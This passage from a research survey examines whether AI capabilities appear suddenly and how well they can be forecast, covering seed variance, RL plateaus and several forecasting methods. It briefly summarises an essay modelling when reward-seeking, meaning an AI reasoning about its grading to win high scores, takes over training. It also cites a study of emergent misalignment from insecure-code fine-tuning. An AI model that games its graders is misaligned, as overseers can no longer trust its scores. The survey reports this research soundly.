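On addition, the high cluster appeared abruptly. No run succeeded at the smallest sizes, but some did very well once the models had three layers (with eight attention heads in each) or two heads per layer (with six layers). Zhao and colleagues call this size the minimum capacity for the task. It is well below the size at which most runs succeeded, which is where a plot of single runs would usually show the jump.

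For a hazardous capability, the minimum capacity matters more, because a developer may get lucky at a scale where most runs fail. The minimum is also harder to find. If 1% of runs succeed at some size, there is a 13% chance that all 200 runs will fail, so an apparent minimum could just be a point where success becomes less rare. The tested sizes were also far apart, since going from one head to two roughly quadruples the number of non-embedding parameters. Still, some limits look real. Every one-layer model failed to count to the longer length, however wide it was, although all of them were almost perfect at the lengths they were trained on.

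Above the minimum scale, larger models aren't always more likely to learn the skill. When the researchers widened four-layer counting models, the success rate fell and then recovered, while the average score of the successful runs kept rising. The average over all runs was therefore U-shaped. Someone who saw only the first half of the curve might conclude that larger models were losing the skill, even though the successful runs were improving.

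The odds can also change abruptly. In a third experiment, small models learned to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". English moves the main auxiliary verb to the front ("Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"). A simpler, wrong rule moves the first auxiliary ("Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"). The questions in the training data fitted both rules, but some of the other sentences had a structure that favoured the correct one. When those sentences made up 10% of the mix, average accuracy jumped from near 0% to 80%. Individual runs scored either 0% or between 80% and 100%, so the share of successful runs must have risen steeply between two neighbouring mixtures.

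Unexpectedly, adding layers made scores on this task depend more on chance. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70%, applying neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models reached 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned to apply the wrong rule consistently.

### A test on a language model

Pretraining a language model hundreds of times would be very expensive, so for their test on MMLU, Zhao and colleagues took a trained Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights. They then trained the whole model further on mixtures of news text and multiple-choice questions, with 80 runs per mixture.

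Accuracy again fell into two clusters. The model's loss on the answers split some low-scoring runs into further clusters that were not visible in accuracy. A version with 1.5 billion parameters succeeded more reliably, but its runs (20 per mixture) also formed clusters at some mixtures.

This is weaker evidence about pretraining than the number of runs suggests, because all 80 runs started with the same knowledge in their earlier layers and mainly had to relearn how to use it. The upper cluster begins at about 25%, the score from guessing, so a run could join it by learning to answer with a valid letter. Zhao and colleagues attribute the sudden gains on MMLU to the answer format. A model pretrained from scratch might depend either more or less on luck than these did. Learning may also be more gradual on ordinary text, since many of the sharp drops that Michaud saw on single tokens disappeared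 when the seed changed.

### Four generations of models

Suppose that a training run's chance of learning some skill is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% in four successive generations of models, and that the runs are independent. The table gives the chance that the skill first appears in each generation, for one developer training one model per generation and for a group of five developers each doing the same.

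| Generation | Chance of success per run | First success, one developer | First success, any of five developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 41% |
| 2 | 30% | 27% | 49% |
| 3 | 60% | 38% | 10% |
| 4 | 90% | 23% | 0.1% |
| None of the four | | 3% | Almost 0% |

For one developer, the skill is most likely to first appear in the third generation, with probability 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.38. A forecaster who knew the odds exactly and named that generation would still be wrong 62% of the time. A forecast of a single threshold leaves out this uncertainty and is also likely to be too late for the industry as a whole. With five developers, there is a 90% chance that at least one model has the skill by the second generation, when a typical model still lacks it.

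Luck also makes past results harder to interpret. In this example, there is about a one in four chance that some generation lacks a skill that the one before it had. The developer might attribute the loss to a change in the training data when the seed alone caused it. A failed test also doesn't show that a scale is safe. If a second-generation model lacks the skill, a new run at the same scale still has a 30% chance of learning it. Even ten failures in a row only rule out success rates above 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

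Averaging over many runs can make sudden jumps look like steady improvement. If successful runs score 90%, failed runs score 0%, and the share that succeed rises over four model generations from 10% to 30%, 60% and 90%, the average score rises from 9% to 27%, 54% and 81%. Yet no model scores close to 27% or 54%. The median goes from 0% to 90% between the second and third generations, which looks like a fixed threshold. A forecaster needs separate curves for the share of runs that succeed and how well the successful ones do.

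If the share of successful runs rises smoothly with scale, it could give early warning, because a few small models would show the skill before most large ones had it. But training enough small models would be expensive. At a size where one run in 20 succeeds, 59 runs are needed for a 95% chance of at least one success. If each run costs a twentieth as much as the large model, all 59 cost about three times as much as the large model. Extrapolating could also mislead, since the odds of success on the counting task got worse before they got better.

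### Repeated runs of larger models

Larger models usually get very similar benchmark scores when they are trained several times. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested ten models with 7 billion parameters that differed only in their starting weights. After 210 billion tokens of training, the standard deviation between runs was at most about 2 percentage points on each of the 13 benchmarks. It would normally have been much larger if some runs had succeeded and others had failed. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores of 54.3%, 54.0% and 54.5% for three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model.

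These results count against large random swings in overall ability, but they don't test the clusters directly. Zhao and colleagues expect clusters only near the scale at which a skill appears, and all ten of the 7-billion-parameter models were still at chance on the standard version of MMLU. Madaan and colleagues saw a sudden gain on MMLU in a 13-billion-parameter model after about 800 billion tokens, but they trained only one such model, so nobody knows how much the timing would have varied between runs.

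A stable average can also hide differences in individual skills. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied ten training runs at each of five Pythia sizes, up to 410 million parameters. Only two of the 50 runs had unusual accuracy for their size, and in both the loss had spiked during training. Yet runs of the same size agreed only moderately on individual questions, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. At the same five sizes, Baherwani and colleagues found that the same skill appeared at different times in different runs.

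Chance seems to matter more for rare text. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of Pythia models trained with different seeds. After the early part of training, runs of the larger models slowly became more similar, while runs of the smallest differed about as much at the end as at the start. On rare tokens, the models they examined differed more at the end of training than at the start. A specialised skill that helps mostly with rare text could therefore vary more between runs than a benchmark average suggests.

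Estimating random variation from a single run would miss this problem. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) used 20 models with a billion parameters each and found that benchmark scores that varied more between seeds also varied more between the last few checkpoints of a single run. Developers can therefore estimate ordinary noise without retraining. But a run that has failed to learn a skill will probably keep failing at those checkpoints, so its scores would look stable.

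The role of chance may depend on the training data as well as on model size. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) reports that changing the random seed can shift benchmark scores by 2 to 4 percentage points in models with 1.3 billion parameters. Allen-Zhu argues that complex reasoning becomes unpredictable when the data lacks problems of intermediate difficulty. A model that sees only one-step and three-step problems may or may not learn the three-step ones after long training, but adding two-step problems would make learning more reliable. If so, a developer who adds such problems could make a skill appear earlier and more predictably.

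Luck might matter less in larger models for skills that smaller models already have, but not for new skills. A frontier model has far more capacity than it needs to copy text or answer simple questions, so it learns these skills reliably. It may have barely enough capacity for the hardest task it can do, and Zhao and colleagues found the most variation when capacity was just above the minimum. To test this, a developer would have to train a frontier model several times, but the largest models in these repeated pretraining experiments had 7 billion parameters.

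Experiments on further training have used larger models, with mixed results. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) used reinforcement learning to improve programming and found a standard deviation of about half a percentage point or less across three runs of a 32-billion-parameter model. In *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (2026), by contrast, runs either learned to solve several kinds of equation or stalled on the easiest kind. With the most promising remedy, six of eight runs got past the easiest kind.

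The clearest sign of a split in a larger model comes from Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model that operates websites, aiming to correct specific mistakes. One mistake was failing to switch on a filter for remote jobs. The original model clicked in the right place 5% of the time, and after training, the rates in five runs were 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76%. On the hardest task, ten runs seemed to form two clusters, with about a 30% chance of landing in the lower one, although the evidence fell just short of the usual standard (*p* = 0.07). The seed explained at most 10% of the variation. Much of the rest came from which training examples each run happened to draw, and some remained even between runs with identical settings, so fixing the seed would not make the outcome repeatable.

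*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) included the largest models in any of these comparisons, at 671 billion parameters, but it measured a tendency rather than a skill. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure computer code, twice each, to see whether they would start to behave badly in general. Three models showed a statistically significant effect in only one of their two runs, partly because of where the cut-off for significance fell. In one of the three, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, good behaviour fell by 1.0 on a ten-point scale in one run and 2.1 in the other. Two runs per model are too few to show whether the results form separate clusters or just vary in the ordinary way.

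## Does reinforcement learning produce sudden gains?

Most of the theories so far concern pretraining. Developers then train language models further by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own successful attempts at a task. On a hard task, the model may have almost no successes to learn from, so it can make no visible progress for much of a training run and then improve very fast.

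### Learning from rare successes

The method suits tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematical problems with a known solution or programs that have to pass a set of tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Each training step has three parts:

1. The model writes several attempts at each problem in a batch.
2. A program checks every attempt and gives it a reward, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure.
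3. The training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make attempts with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable.

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm, compares the score of each attempt at a problem with the average score of all attempts at that problem. If every attempt fails, none scores above average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

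Suppose the model makes 64 attempts per problem. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, at least one attempt succeeds on only 0.6% of problems. At 1 in 1,000 the share is 6%, and at 1 in 100 it is 47%. A higher success rate therefore gives the model more successes to learn from, which raises the success rate further.

A model with one parameter shows how strong this feedback can be. Suppose it chooses between a strategy that always works and one that never does, and the parameter sets the log-odds of choosing the first. If *p* is the probability of success, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm changes it on average at a rate

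d*p*/d*t* ∝ *p*²(1 − *p*)².

While *p* is small, its growth is proportional to *p*², because successes are rare and each one raises a small probability only slightly. In the two-layer S-curve, early growth was proportional to the strength itself, so the curve was much gentler. If *p* starts at 1 in 10,000, reaching 90% success in this model takes only 1.003 times as long as reaching 10%, compared with 1.93 times for the S-curve that starts at a thousandth of its target. If *p* starts at 1 in 100, the wait before the rise is about a hundredth as long, and the ratio is 1.28. Real tasks involve many choices and partly successful strategies, so a real curve could be much less steep.

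Theories based on token frequency do not account for this feedback. In the quanta model, how often a skill is used depends on the training text, so it stays fixed as the network learns. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training examples, so useful examples become more common as it improves.

### A plateau and a jump

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, looked for such a jump on puzzles that no model could have seen in pretraining. They based the puzzles on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about building factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a small programming language for the puzzles, with instructions for removing a colour from the front of the tape and adding one to the end. In the main family of puzzles, a program must accept every tape that contains a given pattern, such as green-green-red-blue-blue, and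 reject all others.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. The researchers then trained it on 742 other puzzles of the same family, with 48 puzzles per step and 16 attempts at each. They compared three ways of rewarding it:

- **All or nothing.** When only fully correct programs earned a reward, the model made no progress.
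- **Partial credit.** When the reward was the share of test cases passed, the model improved at first but levelled off after about 100 steps. Fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its programs were fully correct.
- **Partial credit, then all or nothing.** For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of programs were fully correct. The share then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

With 768 attempts per step, a success rate of 1 in 10,000 would give about one success every 13 steps. Partial credit may have mattered mainly because it brought the model to the point where all-or-nothing rewards had successes to reinforce.

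Sun and colleagues call the jump grokking, but unlike in supervised grokking, the model had not memorised its training examples, and its score on the training puzzles was also near zero during the plateau.

A 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model showed the same pattern on these puzzles, and the Qwen model showed it on two other tasks. The first was a related family of puzzles whose patterns could repeat. Training past the peak made the success rate on that task collapse, so a test late in the run could have missed a skill the model had shown earlier. The second task was to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. The model sometimes succeeded at this before training, so training needed no partial credit, and the success rate jumped from near zero to about 70% around step 200.

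The published settings give the same random seed for all these runs, so they don't show how much the timing depends on luck.

Sun and colleagues also tried to shorten the plateau. When they saved successful attempts and reused up to three of them in later training steps, the jump came earlier but the rise after it was slower. Showing the model which test cases it had failed also made the jump come earlier, but made training less stable.

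Easier puzzles helped only if they were the right kind. After some basic training, the model practised on one of two intermediate families of puzzles, similar in difficulty, before moving on to the main family. It almost completely mastered the main family if it had practised matching repeated patterns, but not if it had practised reading the tape as a number and comparing it with another number.

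On one harder family, even training with partial credit never produced a fully correct program. The partial-credit score rose modestly and then levelled off, much as it had before the jump on the main family, so it was a poor measure of progress.

Pretraining loss could not have predicted when the jump would come either, because every Qwen run started from the same pretrained model. A developer who stopped 400 steps after the switch to all-or-nothing rewards would have had a model that failed nearly every puzzle, even though further training would have enabled it to solve nearly all of them. Sun and colleagues needed about three days for 1,000 steps on 16 processors, so the 450-step plateau lasted a little over a day. In the chess experiments, pretraining loss did predict performance after reinforcement learning, but only when the amount of that training was held fixed.

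### Gaps in difficulty

Training sets usually mix easy and hard problems. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified task that this mix can determine whether progress is steady or abrupt.

In their task, a model starts from one of *d* states and must follow *L* instructions in order, each of which changes the state. This is similar to tracking a deck of cards through a series of shuffles. The model is a one-layer transformer that can already carry out any single instruction, so it only has to learn which instruction to attend to at each step. It earns a reward if its final state is correct.

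The model can learn problems of up to *C* steps from this reward alone, where *C* is a constant that depends on how the model carries out single instructions. On problems more than twice that long, an untrained model is right about once in *d* attempts, and the gradient shrinks exponentially with *L*. Supervised training that shows the model every intermediate state avoids this barrier.

Huang and colleagues then mixed problems of several lengths in equal numbers, starting at *C* steps, with each length *R* times the one before. They measured how long the model takes to go from 99% success at one length to 1% success at the next. Leaving out logarithms and factors common to both cases, this wait is

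- about *d*^(*C*−1) if *R* is very large (technically, if it grows with *d*);
- at most *d*^(*CR*/(*C*+*R*) − 1) if *R* is a fixed number of at least 2.

The table gives values for *C* = 4. The theorems require *d* and *C* to be large enough, so these numbers only illustrate the trend.

| Each length is how many times the last? | Wait before the next length | Relative wait if *d* = 100 |
|---|---|---|
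| 2 | at most *d*^0.33 | 5 |
| 4 | at most *d* | 100 |
| 12 | at most *d*² | 10,000 |
| Very many | about *d*³ | 1,000,000 |

Once the model reaches 1% success at a new length, the time it takes to reach 99% is at most proportional to that length, whatever the value of *R*. A fine-grained mixture therefore makes overall progress look steady by shortening the waits between lengths, not by slowing the learning at each length.

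Attention helps explain why a large gap causes a plateau. Attention weights sum to 1, so the right instruction gets a smaller share when there are more instructions. Suppose it gets half the attention in a problem with *L* instructions. With the same parameters, it would get about a third among 2*L* instructions, but only 1% among 100*L*. At 100*L*, nearly all successes are lucky guesses, which teach the model nothing. Meanwhile, training on the shorter problems continues to sharpen the model's attention even after its score on them is nearly perfect. Eventually its attention is sharp enough for it to learn from the longer problems, and its success on them then rises quickly.

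Huang and colleagues saw both patterns when they trained models to multiply numbers. When the training problems covered a smooth range of lengths, the models progressed steadily from short numbers to long ones. When the lengths were far apart, performance on the longer numbers stayed flat for long periods before jumping, or never improved.

The theory uses the exact average gradient, as if the model made infinitely many attempts at each step. With a few dozen attempts, the wait could be longer and would depend partly on luck. The theory also equates difficulty with length. The puzzle experiments show this is too simple, since two intermediate families were about equally hard but only one prepared the model for the main family. To predict a plateau, a developer would need to know which easier problems require the same method as the hard ones.

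There is also evidence that reinforcement learning can be quite predictable. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2026) tested 13 models and 10 algorithms, and extrapolated the final change in a model's parameters from a short early part of training. This made training up to 2.5 times faster and kept more than 96% of the reasoning performance. But predictable parameters don't guarantee a gradual rise in the score, as the studies of grokking and sparse parity showed. The extrapolation also needs some early learning, which was absent in the Qwen model that trained on all-or-nothing rewards from the start.

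### Sharpening or discovery?

Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at what it can already do. Their main evidence is a measure called pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Suppose a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solves each problem on a test in 5% of attempts. Training raises the success rate to 95% on four-fifths of the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest. The score for a single attempt then rises from 5% to 76%. But with 128 attempts per problem, the base model solves 99.9% of the problems at least once, and the trained model solves only 80%.

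According to Sun and colleagues, Yue and others found this kind of reversal in 2025. Trained models did better than their base models when *k* was small, but the base models caught up or overtook them when *k* was large. Yue and others concluded that the base model sets the limit on what its trained version can do, and Wu and others reached a similar conclusion by a theoretical argument. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Meterez and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes reinforcement learning as amplifying behaviours learned in pretraining.

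Training could even make a model lose some of its correct strategies. A derivation in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) shows that a correct strategy can become less common if it is harder or more specialised than the alternatives. The model shifts to strategies that are easier to use, which would lower pass@*k* at large *k*.

But a high pass@*k* doesn't always mean that a model can reason its way to the answer. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing has a 12% chance of finding it at least once in 128 attempts. Guessing is much less of a problem when the answer is a program that must pass many tests.

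The Manufactoria result is some of the strongest evidence against the sharpening view, because the model went from solving none of the puzzles in 128 attempts each to solving the whole family. Sun and colleagues also cite Liu and others, who found that long reinforcement learning helped with puzzles made of letters that the base model had done poorly on.

In the bouncing-ball experiments, Sun and colleagues trained the model on scenes with one complication each, such as gravity or a moving container. After training, it solved 60–70% of problems that combined two of these complications, up from almost none. The model in *OMEGA* did much worse at combining mathematical skills. Sun and colleagues suggest that parts of a simulation are easier to merge than steps in a mathematical argument. The bouncing-ball model still failed almost completely on special cases in which the ball repeats the same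 path forever, which seem to require a different idea.

But a model that fails 128 times may still have a small chance of success. If the base model failed all 128 attempts on each of the 100 test puzzles (12,800 in total), its average success rate could still have been as high as about 1 in 4,300, at the 95% confidence level. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so it is hard to prove that a skill is completely new. For forecasting, it matters more whether anyone could have found the skill with a realistic number of attempts.

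If the sharpening view is right, sampling heavily from the base model would reveal much of the gain before training. A developer could run thousands of attempts at each problem and assume that training might make the model reliable at any problem with a genuine success. If the model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, the developer would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a success. That is practical for short puzzles with an automatic checker, but expensive for tasks that take hours.

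The Manufactoria experiment shows how this could fail. A test with 128 attempts per puzzle would have given no sign of the coming gain. Even if more attempts had produced a few successes, they would not have shown that training would stall under one reward and succeed under another. Sun and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can both sharpen old skills and produce new ones, depending on the reward, the mix of problems and their difficulty. Huang and colleagues describe similar findings by Zhang and others, in which real gains came mainly from problems just beyond what the model could already do.

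### Which strategies spread?

A related line of research treats strategies as traits that become more or less common during training. It borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology, where the change in a trait's average level depends on how strongly the trait is associated with reproductive success. In reinforcement learning, reward takes the place of reproductive success. If a share *p* of a model's outputs have some trait, the covariance between trait and reward is

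*p*(1 − *p*) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it).

A useful strategy therefore spreads slowly while it is rare. For the same advantage in reward, the covariance is 2,500 times smaller when one output in 10,000 uses the strategy than when half do.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on small language models and found that it closely tracked how common each trait became. Traits became more common if they were associated with higher reward and less common if they were associated with lower reward. A trait that appeared in none of the outputs could not spread. This supports a strict version of the sharpening view, but training could still turn an extremely rare strategy into the usual one.

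Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. They tested it on a range of models and training set-ups. A strategy with an advantage can spread slowly or quickly, so knowing that it has one does not show that it will take over abruptly.

An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, comes closer to predicting an abrupt change. It proposes that more varied training makes an AI system more likely to seek reward, which means reasoning about how its work will be graded and acting to get a high grade. In the essay's mathematical model, the system can approach each environment (a type of training task) either by reward-seeking or by using a skill specific to that environment. Either approach can eventually work perfectly, and the system improves faster at whichever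 it uses more. Improvement in one environment also partly carries over to others. If reward-seeking starts with an advantage and carries over at least as well as the specific skills do, it dominates by the end of training when the number of environments exceeds a critical value. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the higher this critical value is, following roughly a power law.

This threshold separates fully trained models, so two models trained on slightly different numbers of environments could end up with different habits. But the essay assumes that training continues until nothing more changes, and that getting better at one way of doing a task doesn't help with the other way. Its results come from equations and simulations, and it proposes experiments on language models to test whether they show the same threshold.

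## Has any theory predicted a jump before it happened?

All the theories described so far can explain jumps that researchers have already seen, and a few have predicted where jumps would occur in artificial tasks. Almost nobody has used a theory to forecast a jump in a language model before training it. The nearest thing to a fair advance test, in Howe's *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), covers only one mechanism, induction heads, in two-layer transformers.

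### How far each theory has got

Lavie and colleagues relied most on theory. They used the task and the network's design to calculate where attention would switch to copying. Nam and colleagues had to measure one constant to predict when skills would appear. Percolation theory predicted only how far a threshold should move.

The loss-threshold theory has the best record of predicting jumps in ordinary language models, because Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used it to build a forecasting method in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*.

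Other predictions were qualitatively correct but gave no numbers. Baherwani and colleagues correctly expected, based on results from Zhao and colleagues, that the random seed would also affect when a model acquires a skill. In reinforcement learning, *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (2025) reports that accuracy on individual problems rises in a steep S-curve late in training. But its plots include only problems that the model eventually learned, so they can't be used to predict which problems will show a jump in accuracy, or when.

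| Account | Predicted shape | Inputs needed | Measurable before the jump? | Best test so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quanta | Steps on single skills, smooth average loss | Use frequency of the skill, examples needed to learn it | In principle, by counting uses in the training text | Rough order and timing of skills in parity puzzles, though the scaling exponents were off |
| Composition | Slow growth in the number of skills combined, or a jump if one last skill is missing | Reliability of each part, ability to combine them | The parts, yes; the ability to combine them, only partly | Scores on combined skills rose with scale, but nobody located a jump in advance |
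| Percolation | Flat, then a kink | Number of items and links between them | Only in artificial languages | Correct shift of the threshold on one task, wrong on another |
| Loss threshold | Chance, then a gradual rise | Pretraining loss, threshold for the task | Loss, yes; the threshold, by fine-tuning | Forecasts by Snell and colleagues on four benchmarks |
| Attention transitions | Sharp rise | The attention pattern that the skill requires | Yes, if the mechanism is known | Blind forecasts by Howe, correct in 24 of 25 runs |
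| Chance across seeds | A jump in each successful run, a gradual rise in the share of successes | Many runs at each size | Yes, at great cost | Arrival times varied between Pythia runs, as expected |
| Reinforcement-learning plateaus | Long wait, then a fast rise | Starting success rate, reward, gaps in difficulty | Only if successes are common enough to observe | Models learning multiplication plateaued when the gaps were large, but nobody predicted the timing |

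### Fine-tuning small models

Snell and colleagues assume that scores stay at chance until pretraining loss falls to some value *E*, then rise in a straight line. Fine-tuning on the task raises *E*, so weaker models begin to show the ability, and more fine-tuning data raises it further. The method has four steps:

1. Take checkpoints of a small model that all score near chance when given a few examples in the prompt.
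2. Fine-tune each checkpoint on several different amounts of task data, *D*.
3. Fit *E*(*D*) = *k*(log *D*)^α + *C* to the results, where *k*, α and *C* are constants.
4. Extend the curve down to the handful of examples in a prompt. The value of *E* there is the forecast for larger models without fine-tuning.

They fitted the curve on checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, the forecast was within 0.1 of the loss at which scores started to rise. They then left out the strongest checkpoints to see how early the method would still have worked.

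| Benchmark | Lead in training compute | Time at 5× per year |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3-fold | 11 months |
| GSM8K | 3.9-fold | 10 months |
| CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3-fold | 6 months |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9-fold | 5 months |

These leads are less impressive than they look, because any forecast within 0.1 of the correct loss counted as a success. In a separate case study by the same researchers, a 0.15 drop in loss corresponded to an increase from 70 to 325 billion parameters. At that rate, a 0.1 drop corresponds to roughly a two- or threefold increase in size, about as much as the lead on the last two benchmarks. However, many of the errors were well below 0.1.

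The larger models also already existed. Snell and colleagues compared several formulas on the same four benchmarks and found that the one above generally did best, so when they judged the method they had already seen the results it was meant to predict.

The case study contains their one real forecast. It uses APPS, a set of hard programming problems. The three LLaMA 2 models, including the largest, each solved fewer than 0.2% of them. The method predicts that scores will start to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Checking this would require a larger model trained on the same data.

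The method takes the shape of its curve from the loss-threshold account, along with the claim that models with equal loss have equal ability. That claim lets researchers use checkpoints of one small model in place of a series of models, and the rest of the method is curve fitting. Nobody has explained why fine-tuning moves the threshold, and Snell and colleagues don't know whether it speeds up a change inside the model or draws out an ability that is already there. They also expect the method to work less well for AI agents that have to combine many skills.

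### Counting rare successes

A model that fails every question on an ordinary test may still succeed once in 10,000 attempts. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023), Hu, Liu and colleagues measured such rates with a method they call PassUntil. They sampled answers to each question until one or two were correct, or until they reached a limit such as 100,000 attempts.

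To extrapolate, they assume that a model with *N* parameters has a success rate of exp(−*cN*^−α), the formula behind the scoring objection. We can use it to calculate how much earlier the sampling gives warning. If α is 0.5, a model that succeeds 1% of the time has a quarter as many parameters as one that succeeds 10% of the time, and a model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts has a twenty-fifth as many.

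They trained two series of models on different mixtures of text and code. They used models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast the scores of a model with 2.4 billion. One forecast used the average success rate on each test. The other fitted a curve to each question, and also used the loss on the correct answer when successes were too rare.

| Test | Actual success rate | Forecast from averages | Forecast by question |
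|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming), first series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Emoji Movie (naming a film from emoji) | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

The best forecast missed the true value by 0.05%, and the worst in the last column missed by 19%. But the target model used only about 2.6 times the compute of the largest model in the fit, which is seven months of growth at Epoch AI's rate. The target model also failed at least 94% of the time on every test, so these forecasts cover the start of a rise rather than a jump to mastery.

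The method did worse on eight tasks in which models had to pick up unusual patterns from examples. On five of them, success rose faster than the formula allows. On the other three, the smallest models' success rates were too low to measure.

Hu and colleagues proved that if each step of a task follows the formula, growth on the whole task slows relative to the formula, because the hardest step increasingly holds it back. Having several steps therefore can't explain the acceleration. Acceleration can occur if a model has two methods for solving a task and the one that starts out worse improves faster, because it eventually takes over. A curve based on two such methods fitted the data better, but the researchers chose it after seeing the results. If they are right about the cause, early progress can be misleading, because the method that will dominate in a larger model may contribute almost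 nothing in a small one.

Sampling also requires an automatic way to check answers, and it doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, where guesses would swamp the rare real successes.

Berti and colleagues describe work by Zhang and others that forecasts performance on a hard task from scores on simpler tasks that correlate with it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 method by Jones and others, which takes the highest probability of a harmful answer in a small sample of queries and extrapolates to up to 1,000 times as many queries. This method helps estimate how often a finished model will misbehave in wide use, but not what a larger model will be able to do.

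Forecasting is much easier once some models have visibly started to improve. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's scores from models trained with 1,000 times less compute. Snell and colleagues compare this with their own forecasts, which span a fourfold difference in compute.

### Blind forecasts of induction heads

The formula that Aoyama and colleagues fitted for induction heads gives the same result for every run with the same batch size and context length. Howe tried to predict how such runs differ.

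Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the seed. Copying appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Howe set an alarm to go off when a first-layer head gave an average of 10% of its attention to the previous token. The alarm went off a median of 975 steps before copying appeared, and the order of the alarms across runs almost exactly matched the order in which copying appeared (a rank correlation of 0.977). An alarm based on training loss predicted the order equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice.

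To measure false alarms, Howe trained 15 networks that could not learn to copy, ten because their text contained no repetition and five because they had only one layer. The alarm did not go off in any of them. Howe then settled on the rule that copying would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, and published it before starting new runs. The prediction was correct in all 10 runs with a wider network and less repetition, and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language.

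Howe also looked for ways to make the rule fail and found two. In a language where the previous token is useful even without repetition, the rule gave a false alarm in all ten runs that couldn't learn to copy. This fits Singh and colleagues' finding that attention to the previous token does little by itself to produce an induction head. The false alarms disappeared when the rule also required copying to improve slightly at the same time.

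The other failure came from changing the training settings. Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap between the alarm and the skill. Across 80 runs, though, the alarm came about 84% of the way to the skill, so Howe replaced the fixed gap with a prediction that the skill would appear at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm. The new rule was right in all five runs at a new learning rate, but it is much less precise. After an alarm at step 5,500, its range is almost 1,400 steps wide, compared with 300 under the old rule and 1,750 for the whole spread among the original runs.

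These are real forecasts with a measured rate of false alarms, which no other account has. However, they only cover when a model learns a skill during a training run, and nearly every language model learns that skill early. Howe says the method isn't ready for frontier models. Researchers don't know what forms in a model before most of the worrying capabilities appear, and a frontier developer trains a large model only once, without a set of similar models that cannot learn the skill.

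### Warnings that need no known mechanism

*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* argues that developers could watch for the beginnings of unsafe abilities during training and intervene before those abilities develop. Doing this for a skill that nobody understands would require a general measure of change inside the network. The leading candidate is the local learning coefficient (LLC) from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics.

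The LLC describes how precisely a network's parameters have to be set. Suppose a model has one weight, *w*, whose best value is 0. If the loss is *w*², it stays below a small number ε as long as *w* is within ε^(1/2) of 0. If the loss is *w*⁴, *w* only has to be within ε^(1/4), a much wider range. The LLC is the exponent of ε, 1/2 in the first case and 1/4 in the second.

For a whole network, let *V*(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks,

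*V*(ε) ≈ *c* ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(*m*−1),

where λ is the LLC and *c* and *m* are constants. A low value means that many changes to the parameters make no difference, so the network's solution is simple in that sense. Researchers estimate λ by letting the parameters drift randomly around their current values and recording how much the loss rises on average.

The theory implies jumps. In Bayesian statistics, the most probable solution after *n* examples is roughly the one with the lowest value of *nL* + λ log *n*, where *L* is the solution's loss and λ is its LLC. Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one but an LLC 10 higher. The complex solution becomes more probable than the simple one after about 9,100 examples. But calculating this point in advance requires knowing the loss and LLC of a solution that the network hasn't found yet. It is also unclear how closely gradient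 descent follows the Bayesian rule.

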